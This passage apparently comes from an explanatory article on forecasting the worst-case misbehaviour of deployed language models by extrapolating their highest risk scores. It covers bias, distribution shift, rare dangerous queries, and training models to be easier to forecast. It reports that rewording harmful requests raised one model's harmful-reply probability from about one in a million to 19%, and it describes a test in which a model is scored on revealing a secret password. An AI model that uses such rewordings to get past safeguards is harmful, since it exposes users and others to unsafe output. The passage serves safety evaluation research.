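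The forecasts also tend to be too high. The method assumes that about one query in 1,001 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is rarer than that on average, so scores appear to rise too fast as queries get rarer. For a deployment 100 times the size of the sample, the average forecast matches the largest score expected from 4.6 times as many queries. In the worked example, this is like forecasting for 460,000 queries instead of 100,000, which raises the largest p from 1.7% to about 4.4%. The bias grows as the forecast extends further beyond the sample, as Jones and colleagues also observed in their tests, and it may help explain why their forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

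Placing the ten scores slightly differently removes the average bias but not the scatter. Fitting more than ten scores usually reduces the scatter, but the added scores are lower, and if the true relationship curves, they pull the fitted line away from the highest scores.

### The assumption of one distribution

In the misuse tests, the sample and the "deployment" were random parts of one set of queries, so the results show how well the method works on more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it on a different kind of query. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so that a developer could take the sample from earlier use or from a small trial release, but they concede that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may find new uses for it. A developer could make the forecast less vulnerable to such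 changes by updating it as queries arrive after release.

OpenAI used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour and put the resulting error at no more than 2.5-fold, which gives some support to that hope. But a misbehaviour rate averages over a great many conversations, whereas the largest p depends on a single query, and small differences in wording can change p a great deal. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%. So past queries can cover the right subjects but lack the wording that causes the worst failure.

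Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. The test was easy because both parts contained rewordings of the same requests, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

A sample from exactly the right distribution can still miss a rare kind of query. Suppose two queries in 100,000 are of a kind far more dangerous than the rest. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one. The line fitted to the sample then reflects only the other queries, and the forecast can be much too low. The same failure occurs if the dangerous kind appears only after release. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their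 one-in-n scores, provided n is large enough.

They also found underestimates with real prompts. Using the WildChat prompts that the collection marks as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual largest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Picking the worst size makes the method look worse than it usually is, and 44 prompts is a smaller sample than Jones and colleagues used. But the sample and the deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a shift between them can't explain the errors.

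### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small sample and a large deployment set, use the sample to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret, and the score measured how likely the model was to reveal it. The table gives the squared error of the forecast for the largest p, in orders of magnitude.

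| | Same distribution | Shift between sample and deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.08 | 13.83 |
| After training | 0.070 | 0.455 |

If we take square roots, the shift increased the typical error from about 57-fold to 5,000-fold before training, and from 1.8-fold to 4.7-fold afterwards. Training therefore helped about as much with the shift as without it. But the training queries had the same shift as the test queries, so the model had learned from examples like those it would meet in deployment. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the forecast would be under an unanticipated shift.

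### Estimating a quantity and inferring a concept

People who read the top examples use them to draw conclusions about lower-scoring ones, whereas extrapolation uses high scores to estimate still higher ones. The only information extrapolation requires about the ordinary queries is how many there were. It also produces a number that later data can show to be wrong, while people may disagree about whether a passage fits a description.

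The number of ordinary queries in a sample matters much more for forecasting than for reading the top examples. If a researcher adds 500 suspicious queries, the top examples may become more informative, but the forecast will probably be too high because the top scores no longer occur at their natural rate. The researcher would need importance weights to correct the forecast.

A forecast also doesn't describe the query whose p it predicts. A developer who learns that the worst of 100,000 queries has a p of 1.7% still doesn't know what to fix. Reading the ten queries used to fit the line might suggest a cause, but the worst query in deployment may be of a different kind.

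For the unit with two meanings, reading the top examples and extrapolating from their activations can both fail on the same sample. A passages activate the unit at 8 to 10, and B passages activate it at 2 to 4. A random sample of 1,000 passages from that invented corpus has an 82% chance of containing no A passages. The ten highest activations would then all come from B passages, and a reader would miss A. If activations are spread evenly within each range, extrapolating a line through those ten would predict a highest activation of about 6 among 100,000 passages. The actual highest would be about 9.9 and come from an A passage.
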